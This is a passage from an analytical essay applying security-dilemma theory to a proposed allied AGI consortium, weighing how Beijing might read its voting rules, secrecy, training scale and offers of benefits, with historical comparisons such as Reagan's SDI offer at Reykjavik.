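Warships look different from cargo ships, so a government can check compliance with a naval treaty without searching every ship. Civilian and military nuclear programs are harder to tell apart, but nuclear technology is confined to a small part of a country's economy and military. Governments could therefore accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, because inspectors would learn little about the rest.

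Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widely used in both sectors. In the Perry World House and RAND chapter, Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. To find out what a model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. That access could expose military weaknesses and a company's most valuable secrets, so a government might refuse inspection even if it had kept its promises.

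The argument is strongest against rules about how countries use AI. Inspectors might be able to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, such as MacAskill's, just by counting chips and checking how long they had been running, without examining the model or knowing what it was for. They would still have to find secret data centers, and the limit would have to fall as training methods improved.

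Vaynman and Volpe distinguish civilian from military uses, whereas Jervis distinguishes defense from attack. A military system may be purely defensive, and economic growth from civilian uses can pay for an invasion fleet. Even if Beijing knew exactly which allied systems belonged to the armed forces, it would still have to work out which of them could be used to attack China.

### Marking military systems

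Vaynman and Volpe do not think AI has to make weapons and civilian machines look alike. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles in much the same way as the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s, the two were easier to tell apart because of choices officials had made for other reasons. The missiles were in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept their liquid-fuel rockets above ground to lift heavy loads.

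They propose that leading states and companies make such choices deliberately, through what they call an "AI cartel". Its members would give military AI systems features that civilian ones lack, such as cryptographic watermarks, special chips, isolated networks, or a record of each decision that a person can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to share military AI with countries that ignored the rules.

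Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to cooperate for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers, and a company outside the agreement could lose that business. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The proposal seems plausible for drones and missiles that carry AI. It would be harder to make work for AGI, though Vaynman and Volpe say their analysis covers AGI too. They assume that the leading countries will reach each milestone at nearly the same time and that commercial development will keep breakthroughs visible. They say an agreement would be too risky to join if the first country to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its rivals, or if a member could gain a large and lasting advantage by cheating.

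A consortium would work against both assumptions. Its supporters want a long lead, and a government project that feared theft would probably be more secretive than a company looking for customers. Vaynman and Volpe also reject an arrangement run by one dominant power, partly because China has kept producing competitive models despite American export controls. They count China among the countries with significant AI capabilities, so a project that excluded China would make a cartel of the leading powers hard to build.

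Watermarking military systems also would not prove that unmarked systems are civilian. If the consortium put marked copies of its AGI in weapons and kept an unmarked copy for research, the unmarked copy could still plan a war or break into a network. Special chips would not solve this if the AGI also ran on ordinary ones. Beijing might therefore learn from the scheme which missiles used AI, but not what the AGI behind them was doing.

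### Kot's evidence from export controls

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that governments judge a technology partly by who has it. Kot points out that Taiwan has long dominated advanced chip manufacturing, yet Washington worries more about China's technological rise. The example fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Taiwan is friendly to the United States.

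According to Kot, two features of a country make its technology harder to interpret. One is the state's power over business, because a government that can direct companies can order them to help the armed forces. The other is close ties between civilian and military industry, which let discoveries pass easily from one to the other. Outsiders can look for evidence of both in a company's owners, defense contracts, sources of finance and executives' backgrounds.

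Kot tests this on American policy toward China. Under Mao Zedong, the state controlled nearly all business. Later leaders allowed private companies, and by 2007 private property had firmer legal protection. But from the 1990s the government drew civilian technology companies into defense work. Xi Jinping developed this into a national strategy called Military-Civil Fusion and reasserted the state's power over the economy.

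Since the 1990s, Washington had approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian customers in China and refused sales that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. It also kept an Entity List of foreign organizations it did not trust, created in 1997 to counter weapons of mass destruction and broadened in 2007. Checking how a buyer used a product was slow and costly, and a listed company could start again under another name. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Kot attributes this change partly to Washington's belief that it could no longer separate civilian buyers from military ones.

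The export controls were hard to interpret. American officials said the Chinese military had used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". An industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have considered such rules an act of war. Kot finds no agreement among scholars on whether such controls are defensive or offensive.

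The timing fits Kot's argument, but he has only one case, and he uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened Washington felt. Over the same years, China also became richer and stronger, and advocates of a harder line gained influence in Washington. Either change could have produced tighter controls even if Chinese companies had been easy to classify. Kot does not claim to have found the only cause.

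He mentions in passing a case which suggests that hostility can also lead governments to abandon a distinction they once accepted. The Declaration of London of 1909 divided wartime cargo into goods for war, goods with both military and civilian uses, and goods unlikely to help an army. Governments dropped these categories when the First World War began, because any trade, even in civilian goods, freed an enemy's resources for the fighting.

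### How a consortium would look from Beijing

Kot studies how Washington sees China, but a Chinese analyst could apply the same indicators to the allies. The comparison below uses MacAskill's plan.

| What an analyst might check | Competing American companies | The consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Mostly private investors | Governments hold all the voting shares, and Washington holds 52 percent |
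| Who makes the main decisions | Executives and boards, under legal and political pressure | Member governments, by vote |
| Links to defense and intelligence | Vary by company; several have moved from refusing defense work to seeking it | Five of the nine founding governments already share intelligence |

By these measures, the consortium would look more threatening than the companies it replaced. An American company can refuse a military request, or at least argue about it in public, which would be harder for a project in which Washington holds most of the votes. Since the project would hire existing AI companies, the people who built chatbots for hospitals might also build its AGI. If Beijing reasoned about the allies as Kot thinks Washington reasoned about China, it might stop treating any of their leading AI companies as civilian.

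The difference may be smaller than the table suggests, because Beijing may already regard American technology companies as part of the American defense effort. Kot cites research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defense innovation more deeply than China does, and that China has seen this system as a serious threat since the late 1990s. He left Chinese perceptions out of his study partly because they seem to have varied so little. If Beijing's suspicion is that steady, moving AGI from companies to a consortium might barely change it, and Kot's indicators would explain Chinese views less well than American ones.

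An alliance might look safer to Beijing than the United States acting alone. In the same collection, Mueller suggests that a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. Jervis observed that coalitions of roughly equal states have usually defended the existing order, because the members would quarrel over the gains from conquest. Most major campaigns of expansion were led by one dominant country, such as Napoleon's France or Hitler's Germany. MacAskill's consortium falls between these cases. Its smaller founders could block major decisions, but that would reassure Beijing only if it believed they would use their votes against Washington.

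### Which world the consortium belongs to

The consortium best fits the world where defense has the advantage but outsiders cannot distinguish defense from offense. The evidence that they could not is fairly strong, since the same AGI would serve both purposes and the facts Beijing could most easily observe would mainly reveal the project's size.

The advantage of defense is less certain because it depends on Fearon's argument that China's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because they let both sides feel safe at once even though neither can protect its cities. As long as its weapons could survive an attack, China can tolerate a good deal of doubt about what the allies want and would not have to race at the first ambiguous sign.

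Jervis thought security seekers could probably live together in such a world if they had roughly equal power and did not demand too much safety. A consortium that sought a monopoly on AGI would make both conditions harder to meet. Nuclear weapons would do little to protect Chinese companies from hacking or the Communist Party from a campaign to undermine it. In those areas, a large allied lead could bring conditions much closer to the doubly dangerous world. But if the allies found a way to prove what their machines were doing without giving away the model, Beijing would have to guess less about the project.

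Chinese leaders might also misjudge which of Jervis's worlds they were in. Jervis thought the 1950s were safer because leaders in both superpowers didn't fully understand the danger of relying on vulnerable bombers and missiles. If they had, they would have felt more pressure to strike first. European leaders made a much more harmful mistake before 1914, when they overrated the advantage of attacking. A Chinese government that believed the boldest Western predictions about AGI could make the same mistake, even if its own missiles were safe.

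## Design choices that make a consortium look defensive or offensive

The founders of a consortium would decide who votes, who sees the work, how large the project is and what outsiders receive, though they could not change what AGI can do. Beijing could learn something about their motives from any decision that a greedy coalition would be less likely to make. The founders would also have to allow for the possibility that Beijing is greedy, because a concession that calms a frightened government can help an ambitious one catch up. The table applies both tests to the main features of MacAskill's plan.

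| Feature | What a security-seeking Beijing might infer | Would a greedy coalition do the same? | What a greedy Beijing would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of benefiting all humanity | Almost nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| Founders are US allies and chip suppliers, without Taiwan | The allies can cut off its chips, but made a small concession over Taiwan | Mostly, though it would have more reason to include Taiwan | Little |
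| 52 percent US vote, with allied consent for major decisions | Washington runs the project, but its allies may restrain it | It would want the majority and resist the consent rule | A chance to block decisions by putting pressure on four founders |
| No rule on military access | The allies' armed forces will use the AI | Yes | Nothing, but a ban would give it a military opening |
| Strong secrecy | The allies fear theft, or have something to hide | Yes | Nothing, but openness could give it the model |
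| Much larger training runs | China will fall far behind | Yes | Nothing, but smaller runs would help it catch up |
| Benefits for countries that stop frontier training | The offer is worth considering if the allies can be trusted to pay | It would promise them, but be less willing to pay early | Money and restricted AI services |
| Invitation to China | China may invest but not decide | It might, if it expected China to refuse | Chips, profits and a seat on the board |

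### The aim, the founders and the armed forces

MacAskill states the project's aim as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive or destabilizing uses. A coalition that wanted to dominate China could adopt the same words without giving anything up. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions. He expects them to judge a state by its actions when its words and actions differ.

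The draft treaty would have the founders limit the goals that developers give the AI, so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. This provision is less prominent but more informative about the founders' motives, because a greedy American government would want an AI loyal to itself and would be less willing to accept the limit. But the draft gives outsiders no right to test the model or watch its training, so Beijing would have to trust that the founders had applied the limit.

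MacAskill's draft makes a concession to Beijing by leaving Taiwan off the list of founders and calling it "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics. A greedy coalition would have more reason to include the island, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The concession is small, though, because MacAskill still wants Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, to expand production for the project and refuse sales to countries that are not in good standing. China could therefore lose its supply of chips despite the concession on Taiwan's status.

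The plan has no rule about whether the members' armed forces may use the AI. MacAskill hopes that a monopoly would reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military uses and make it easier to ban some of them. But a monopolist could also develop such uses without fearing that anyone would respond in kind. A security-seeking coalition might leave out a rule because it wanted AI for air defense, and a greedy one would leave it out too. The omission is therefore weak evidence of motive, but Chinese planners would have to assume that the armed forces would get the AI.

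A complete ban on military use would be much better evidence of peaceful aims, if Beijing could confirm it. But it would be dangerous if China were greedy and gave AI to its own forces. The founders could instead require allied consent for any attack that used the AI and leave each member free to protect its own networks and territory. Because members could use the same model for attack and defense, this rule would work only if they watched one another and were willing to object.

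### Whether allies would restrain Washington

Mueller suggests that allies might reassure Beijing by restraining Washington, which assumes that they can restrain it. In MacAskill's plan, their power to do so is weaker than it first appears. Washington can decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the nine founders together have 67 percent. If one of the smaller founders dissented, the other eight would have about 65 percent and would need votes from outside the group.

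That small margin could disappear. Companies can buy part of the remaining 23 percent, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, countries would hold only 77 percent of the shares, and the United States, with 52 percent, would have 52/77, or 67.5 percent, of the votes. The draft is unclear about whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity or only to votes. If it applies only to votes, the United States could then pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty, though under the main proposal it would still need five other founders to agree.

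The requirement that allies consent separately to major decisions is the best evidence of restraint in the plan, because a government that wanted AGI for conquest would not want to ask New Zealand and the Netherlands first. Those decisions include deploying a model. If giving the model to American military hackers counted as deployment, any four allies could stop it, but if it counted as an ordinary contract, Washington could approve it alone. A security-seeking Beijing would want to know which rule applied. The veto also gives a greedy Beijing a way to freeze the project, by threatening the trade of four countries.

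The allies would also have to be willing to use their votes against Washington. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that every ally fears both abandonment, in which its partner fails to support it when it needs help, and entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a conflict over something it doesn't care about. Strong support for a partner makes abandonment less likely, but it can make the partner more aggressive and so increase the risk of entrapment.

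Fear of entrapment would lead the allies to restrain Washington. Japan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles, and Germany and the Netherlands sell a great deal to China. None of them would want an American cyberattack to start a war. But all of them rely on the United States for defense, and in a consortium they would also rely on it for most of their advanced AI. An ally that feared abandonment more than entrapment would probably vote with Washington.

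Snyder described this imbalance in NATO. The European members depended directly on American protection, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to keep them out of Soviet control. He thought this interest made the United States unlikely to abandon them, which left them fairly free to quarrel with Washington. If the same is true of the consortium, the smaller founders could object without much fear. They would be less free to object if American leaders came to believe that AGI could protect the United States without allies.

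The smaller founders do have leverage over Washington. MacAskill lists threats that other democracies could use to bring the United States into an international project. They could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, supply China instead, or forbid their citizens to work on American AI. Most of this leverage is strongest before they sign the treaty. Snyder observed that a country restrains an ally by threatening not to support it, and that the threat works best when the country's own commitment is loose. Joining the consortium would tighten the founders' commitment and rule out supplying China. Refusing to sell more machines could delay the next data center but would not affect those already running.

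The kill switches and the divided weights are meant to replace the leverage that the allies give up. They would improve on past arrangements. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States invaded from Kuwait instead. An ally with a working kill switch could do more than withhold its own help, because it could stop the computers. But half the data centers would be on American soil, where a government prepared to break the treaty could disconnect the switches. Dividing the encrypted weights would protect them only until the founders combined them to run the model. Someone who controlled the machines might then make a full copy.

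The allies would have strong reason to use these measures if Washington turned on them, but they might have less reason to resist an American campaign against China, especially if they feared China too. Beijing's main concern is whether four allied governments would stop an operation against China that did them no harm.

### How allies can make the threat larger

Chinese leaders might see the same allies as part of an encirclement. In Snyder's model of how alliances form, no state is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others. Some ally for safety. The rest cannot know that this alliance is only defensive, so they form another, and nobody ends up safer. He adds that an alliance against a state that has clearly shown it is expansionist is not self-defeating in this way. The founders might think this exception applies to China, but Chinese leaders would not.

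The allies would bring little computing power to the project, but they could close off China's alternatives. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and chemicals, and South Korea makes much of the world's high-speed memory. While these countries decide separately what to sell, China can hope to play them off against the United States. It would lose much of that hope if they joined the project. Data centers in several countries would also be harder to destroy, and an attack on one could draw its host country into the conflict. Mueller counts spreading facilities among allies as a way to protect an AI program.

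Allies can also prevent a conciliatory government from easing tensions. Snyder writes that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before 1914, understood Germany's fear of encirclement and knew that closer ties with France and Russia were provoking it. He did little to ease that fear because he worried that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. Similarly, an American president might want to offer China a kill switch, but four nervous allies could block the change to the treaty.

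Snyder thought the Cold War superpowers could make concessions to each other more easily because they worried less about losing their allies. In a consortium, the United States might have some of that freedom because it would be by far the strongest member, but less than it had in the Cold War because it could not easily replace the Dutch chipmaking machines.

A simple calculation shows what the allies would have to add. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington will restrain itself, and that if it doesn't, its allies will stop it with probability *r*. The total probability of restraint is then:

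*0.60 + 0.40r*

*r* would have to be about one in six to reach the earlier illustrative threshold of 0.67, and three in eight if the allies made the project strong enough to raise the threshold to 0.75. A large coalition is therefore more reassuring than the United States alone only if its members are quite likely to say no. Nobody knows how likely that is. Mueller offers his suggestion only as a possibility, and the vote shares give Beijing little reason to be confident that members would say no.

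### Larger training runs

MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental rules. A coalition that wanted to dominate China would also take these steps, so they wouldn't show China that a consortium's aims were defensive.

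Larger training runs reveal little about the allies' motives but greatly increase what China stands to lose. If China is greedy, these runs help protect the allies without conceding anything to China. Large runs are therefore desirable under the deterrence model, but they are also the feature that China has most reason to fear under the spiral model.

The effect of speed is also disputed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that racing makes developers cut corners. MacAskill's project would have the speed Kreps recommends without giving Beijing much transparency.

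The founders could pause training to show that they wanted the lead for the sake of caution. A data center that drew 150 megawatts during training would draw far less with its chips switched off, and outside analysts could probably detect the difference. A greedy coalition would be reluctant to leave such expensive machines idle. But if the allies were six months ahead and paused for three while China continued, they would lose half their lead, and a greedy China would use the pause to catch up.

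### Secrecy

The draft treaty requires security strong enough that even a state's hackers could not steal the models. MacAskill wants this partly because a thief could build a more advanced system without the same care. A greedy coalition would protect its models just as strictly, so the security itself is no evidence of bad intent, but it would hide much of the evidence about what the models were for. Mueller sees the same conflict more generally, since sharing technology and being open about its development may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack.

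The founders could ease this conflict by separating information about how to build the model from information about what they intend to do with it. If Beijing obtained the weights or the training methods, it could copy the project. It could do much less with:

- the full text of the treaty and any side agreements
- the results of votes on major decisions
- a list of customers and military contracts
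- the number of chips and when they were switched off
- the rules that the AI has to follow

A greedy coalition might publish a false version of any of these, but nine governments would then have to keep quiet, and some might object to what the coalition was hiding. MacAskill counts the number of participants as a weakness because it makes secrets harder to keep, but it would also make the published information more believable to Beijing. A project run by one government with a small staff would be safer from theft, but it could also hide an offensive purpose more easily.

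Even so, a list of customers would not show what they asked the AI to do. Only usage records would show that, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspections applies to those records too.

### Rules for outsiders and the invitation to China

MacAskill would cut off AI-related trade with countries that are not in good standing. Such a threat can fail even if it is severe and the target believes it. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that the target must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies, because otherwise it has little reason to give in.

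The plan gives Beijing several reasons for doubt:

- A country loses its good standing if it makes cyberattacks or takes "other aggressive action" against members. Western governments already accuse China of hacking, so it might fail the test on the first day.
- The members decide whether a country meets the conditions, and the founders have enough votes to do so on their own.
- Only members have the right to buy frontier chips, so China could end its largest training runs and still not get the chips.

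The founders could make the rules clearer with little sacrifice by defining aggressive action, ignoring anything that happened before the treaty, and letting a panel that included neutral countries settle disputes. These rules would deprive a greedy coalition of a convenient excuse, though they would also leave a security-seeking one with somewhat less flexibility. The main argument for leaving the founders some discretion is that a greedy China might cheat in ways that were hard to prove.

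A greedy coalition could also invite China to join if it expected Beijing to refuse shares that came without a veto. If China accepted, however, the founders would have to give it the right to buy frontier chips, a share of the profits and, once it had contributed more than 1 percent of the investment, a seat on the board.

Membership would give a greedy state valuable things, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would really let China in. The founders would make a better impression by publishing the entry conditions in advance and admitting any country that met them.

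### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In 1983, US President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles, including defenses based in space. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States strike first. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan had offered to share SDI by the time they met in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

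Reagan made a fuller offer at Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11, 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that afternoon, he said the United States would immediately sign a treaty committing it to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also addressed two Soviet fears, saying that the United States was not developing the defenses as weapons to attack the Soviet Union, and that it neither had nor wanted the ability to strike first and then block the Soviet response. He argued that once the missiles were gone, neither side could gain an advantage by combining them with defenses.

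He supported the offer with an example of past restraint. After the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting them under international control. "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't," he told Gorbachev.

Gorbachev asked for a limit on the technology itself. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session on October 12, he wanted both countries to promise to stay for ten years in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. During that time they would eliminate their long-range nuclear weapons and could research and test space-based defenses only in laboratories. Reagan agreed to the ten years but not to the laboratory limit. He repeated that the United States would make the defenses available, and asked what objection there could be "unless something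 is being hidden". He also wondered whether the Soviet Union might want to build new missiles later and leave the United States without a defense against them.

This is close to the mistake Butterfield and Jervis describe. Reagan was so sure of his own good intentions that he saw Soviet fear as a sign that the Soviets had bad ones. Gorbachev answered that a country with evil designs would not have proposed such deep cuts. They disagreed about the laboratory limit until the end and left without an agreement.

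Gorbachev did not believe that the United States would give away its most advanced weapons research when it had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Parting Shot*, which relayed another newspaper's account of the meeting, quoted him as telling Reagan, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us."

The offer had other weaknesses even if Reagan was sincere. No one had yet built the shield, so a treaty could not specify what the United States would share. The defenses would come only after the ten years, by which time the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles and Reagan would have been out of office for more than seven years. American officers would also have had good reason to object, because anyone who received the shield could study how to defeat it.

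The United States could have made the offer more credible by sharing something earlier. It could have started by selling oil equipment, then brought Soviet scientists into the research, and delivered parts of the shield as each group of missiles was destroyed. Either side could have stopped if the other did. The laboratory limit was simpler, because the Soviet Union could watch for tests in space and would not have needed to trust a future president. But the limit would have slowed SDI, which Reagan had promised Americans he would not give up. SDI never produced a working shield in space, so he might have given up less by accepting the limit than he thought.

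MacAskill's promises are better than Reagan's in one respect, because the project could start paying out profits and providing AI services before it had AGI, while China still had something to bargain with. Mueller thinks rewards tend to work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well and when the giver has little incentive to stop them. Regular payments could meet both conditions. The promises to share newly valuable resources fairly and to respect sovereignty are more like Reagan's offer, because they would matter most after the allies had become much stronger.

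The draft treaty's interim status is also a weakness. Members would settle the permanent terms within five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. China would thus have to give up its independent work before negotiating those terms, and by then the project might have AGI and no longer need China's cooperation. The founders could set the permanent minimum benefits in advance. They would also have to answer a modern version of Gorbachev's complaint, since Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China while MacAskill proposes to share what those chips will produce.

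### What reassurance costs

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that to prove it wants only security, a state often has to make itself more vulnerable in case its rival is an aggressor. Smaller gestures are safer, but they are weaker evidence of peaceful motives because a greedy state could make them too.

Jervis argues that in a doubly stable world, peaceful states can reveal themselves by buying only defenses. Montgomery replies that defenses are such a good investment in that world that aggressors would buy them too, so a peaceful state would have to make large concessions to stand out. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives safely only if defense and attack are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

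Two of his examples, both Soviet, show how much the form of a concession can matter. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, but he also said that nuclear missiles had made large armies less necessary, so a Western government could see the cut as a cheaper way to stay strong. In 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Those divisions would have led an invasion of the West, so withdrawing them revealed more about Soviet intentions. They also helped keep the Soviet bloc together, and Eastern Europe's communist governments fell within about a year.

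The consortium meets neither of Montgomery's conditions if defense has the advantage, as Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests, and Beijing can't tell defensive AI from offensive AI. Several of the most reassuring things the allies could do would indeed be risky, such as opening the laboratories, limiting their training runs without waiting for China, or keeping AI from their own armed forces. Giving China a kill switch would be too, because China could use it in a crisis over Taiwan.

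But Montgomery is writing about changes in military posture. A consortium could also give up money or freedom of action, which would leave it less exposed. The best candidates are:

- allied consent for attacks that use the AI, but not for defense, so that pressure on four founders could not leave the others unprotected
- published rules for good standing and membership, with a neutral panel to settle disputes
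- payments and AI services that begin before AGI and stop if China breaks the agreement
- minimum benefits that the founders cannot renegotiate after they have AGI

Each would burden a greedy coalition more than a peaceful one, because the greedy coalition would want to attack, invent excuses or stop paying. None would give China the weights or a military lead, although the payments would make it richer. Mueller also points out that most ways of protecting AI facilities create little ability to attack anyone. Hardened data centers and better intruder detection would let the allies reveal more with less risk, although they would not prove that the allies were peaceful.

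Rosato's *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, design choices such as better voting rules would not stop China from trying to catch up. But China could compete without launching a crash program, just as the United States and the Soviet Union competed while limiting some of their weapons.

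How much these safer measures could achieve depends on how much Beijing thinks it has to lose. In the earlier illustration, news of the consortium reduced Beijing's trust to 0.63. To raise it to 0.67, the allies would need a package that a security-seeking coalition would be about 1.2 times as likely to accept as a greedy one. Clear rules and early payments might be enough for that. To reach 0.75, the ratio of those likelihoods would have to be about 1.7. If Beijing expected an allied monopoly on AGI to be ruinous and so needed trust of 0.92, the ratio would have to be about seven, and the allies would probably have to take some of the risks that Montgomery describes.

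## What each model predicts Beijing would do

If the allies announce a consortium on MacAskill's terms, the two models predict different sequences of Chinese responses, though these overlap a good deal. The sequences below are inferences from the models, and they assume that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously. If those leaders thought AGI was decades away, they might do little more than complain.

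### If Beijing is frightened

In the spiral model, the Chinese government seeks security and expects the consortium to leave it at the allies' mercy. In the first weeks, Beijing condemns the project and asks for talks. It wants limits on military use, inspections on both sides and a vote that counts. The allies know they mean no harm, so they suspect Beijing is only trying to slow them down.

Within months, Beijing takes closer control of its leading laboratories. No Chinese company has enough chips to match the consortium, so officials pool the companies' chips. They also restrict researchers' foreign travel to prevent leaks. The government spends heavily on domestic chips, power plants and data centers, and its intelligence agencies try to learn how close the allies are to AGI. The allies discover some of the intrusions and tighten security, so Beijing knows less about the project and becomes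 more suspicious of it. Officials in Washington see state control of the laboratories as proof that Chinese AI was always military.

In the spiral model, Beijing turns to countries outside the founding group for energy, minerals and markets over the next year or two, and the allies see a hostile bloc forming. Chinese developers shorten their safety tests because every month seems to matter, and the allies then shorten theirs. The competition slows if the allies offer a reassurance that Beijing believes. Otherwise it continues until someone has AGI or the weaker side considers using force while it still can.

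### If Beijing is greedy

In the deterrence model, Chinese leaders understand that the allies have no plans to attack them. They want to know whether the allies will stick together and carry out their threats.

The deterrence model predicts that Beijing would probe for weakness in the first months. It would threaten the trade of the most exposed founding members, smuggle chips through third countries and steal what it could from the consortium's laboratories. It would also take control of its own laboratories and spend more on them, because AGI would help it get what it wants. If the Netherlands or South Korea wavered, Beijing would press harder. It might offer to sign a safety agreement in return for chips, and then cheat on it.

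Under the deterrence model, if the founders hold firm and their lead keeps growing, Beijing eventually decides that the race is a waste of money. It has little reason to cut corners on safety in a race it expects to lose. After a year or two of testing the allies, it bargains quietly over the terms of good standing. A concession in the first year would delay this, because Beijing would take it as a sign that more were coming.

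### The case for a clear lead

Aschenbrenner argues for the second sequence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead could mean. He credits the American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

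He would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. The allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He argues that Chinese leaders would agree because they would know they could not win.

He considers an earlier treaty fanciful, because either side could gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash program. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. This part of his argument doesn't require a greedy China, since each side would break the treaty partly out of fear that the other would. He needs the deterrence model only for the later claim that Beijing would make a deal if its position were hopeless.

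Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he infers danger from its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, its designs on Taiwan and its wish for a China-centered world order. Much of this record shows how far the party will go to stay in power at home, which is a poor guide to whether it would exploit allied restraint abroad. Its aims for Taiwan and the world order are better evidence of greed, although Beijing describes its claim to Taiwan as defensive.

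Aschenbrenner also wants the allies to keep a lead of about two years, because a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and they might need to pause for six months at a critical point. But he also explains how China could catch up. Writing in 2024, he judged that its chips cost only two to three times as much for the same performance, and that in a decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected the American lead in algorithms to disappear unless the laboratories greatly improved their security. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start from the allies' position and might overtake them by being less careful.

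Amodei's version depends less on a sudden victory. Under the entente he proposed in 2024, the bargain would gradually look better to Beijing as more countries joined. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. This could preserve a lead without a sprint, because the allies would need only to stop helping China. However, a frightened Beijing might not distinguish that from a sprint.

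A simple calculation shows what either version needs. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to Beijing and losing it is worth nothing. A deal is worth 40 if the allies keep it and nothing if they break it. If *w* is Beijing's chance of winning and *h* is the chance that the allies honor the deal, Beijing should take the deal when:

*40h > 100w*

If Beijing has a 30 percent chance of winning, it must be more than 75 percent sure that the allies will keep their word to accept the deal. If its chance falls to 10 percent, it needs to be only 25 percent sure. This is the strongest form of the deterrence argument, because a clear allied lead makes even a doubtful promise worth accepting. The argument also applies to a frightened government, provided the deal leaves it safe.

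The weak point in this argument is that a growing allied lead may lower both Beijing's chance of winning the race and the chance that the allies honor a deal. Suppose Beijing values winning at 100, an honored deal at 40, and any other outcome at 0. If the lead cuts Beijing's chance of winning from 30 to 10 percent, the value of racing falls from 30 to 10. But suppose the chance that the allies honor the deal also falls, from 80 to 20 percent, because they no longer need China's cooperation. The deal's value then drops from 32 to 8, and Beijing refuses a deal it would have accepted before the lead grew. Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse, because if a lead of months can be decisive, there may be very little time in which Beijing knows it will lose and the allies still have a reason to bargain.

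### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence make racing self-defeating. It does not separately analyze a consortium. The paper assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The American lead would vanish if China could steal the technology, and China might attack the project if it could not.

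According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case the United States has no rival to race against.
- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely to work for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff.
- China believes it can win, so the race is close and the safety margin that was supposed to justify it is gone.

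They also argue that only very rapid progress could give one country such an advantage, and that rapid progress would make the system harder to control. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country. A government that understood all this would prefer mutual restraint, so the game is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

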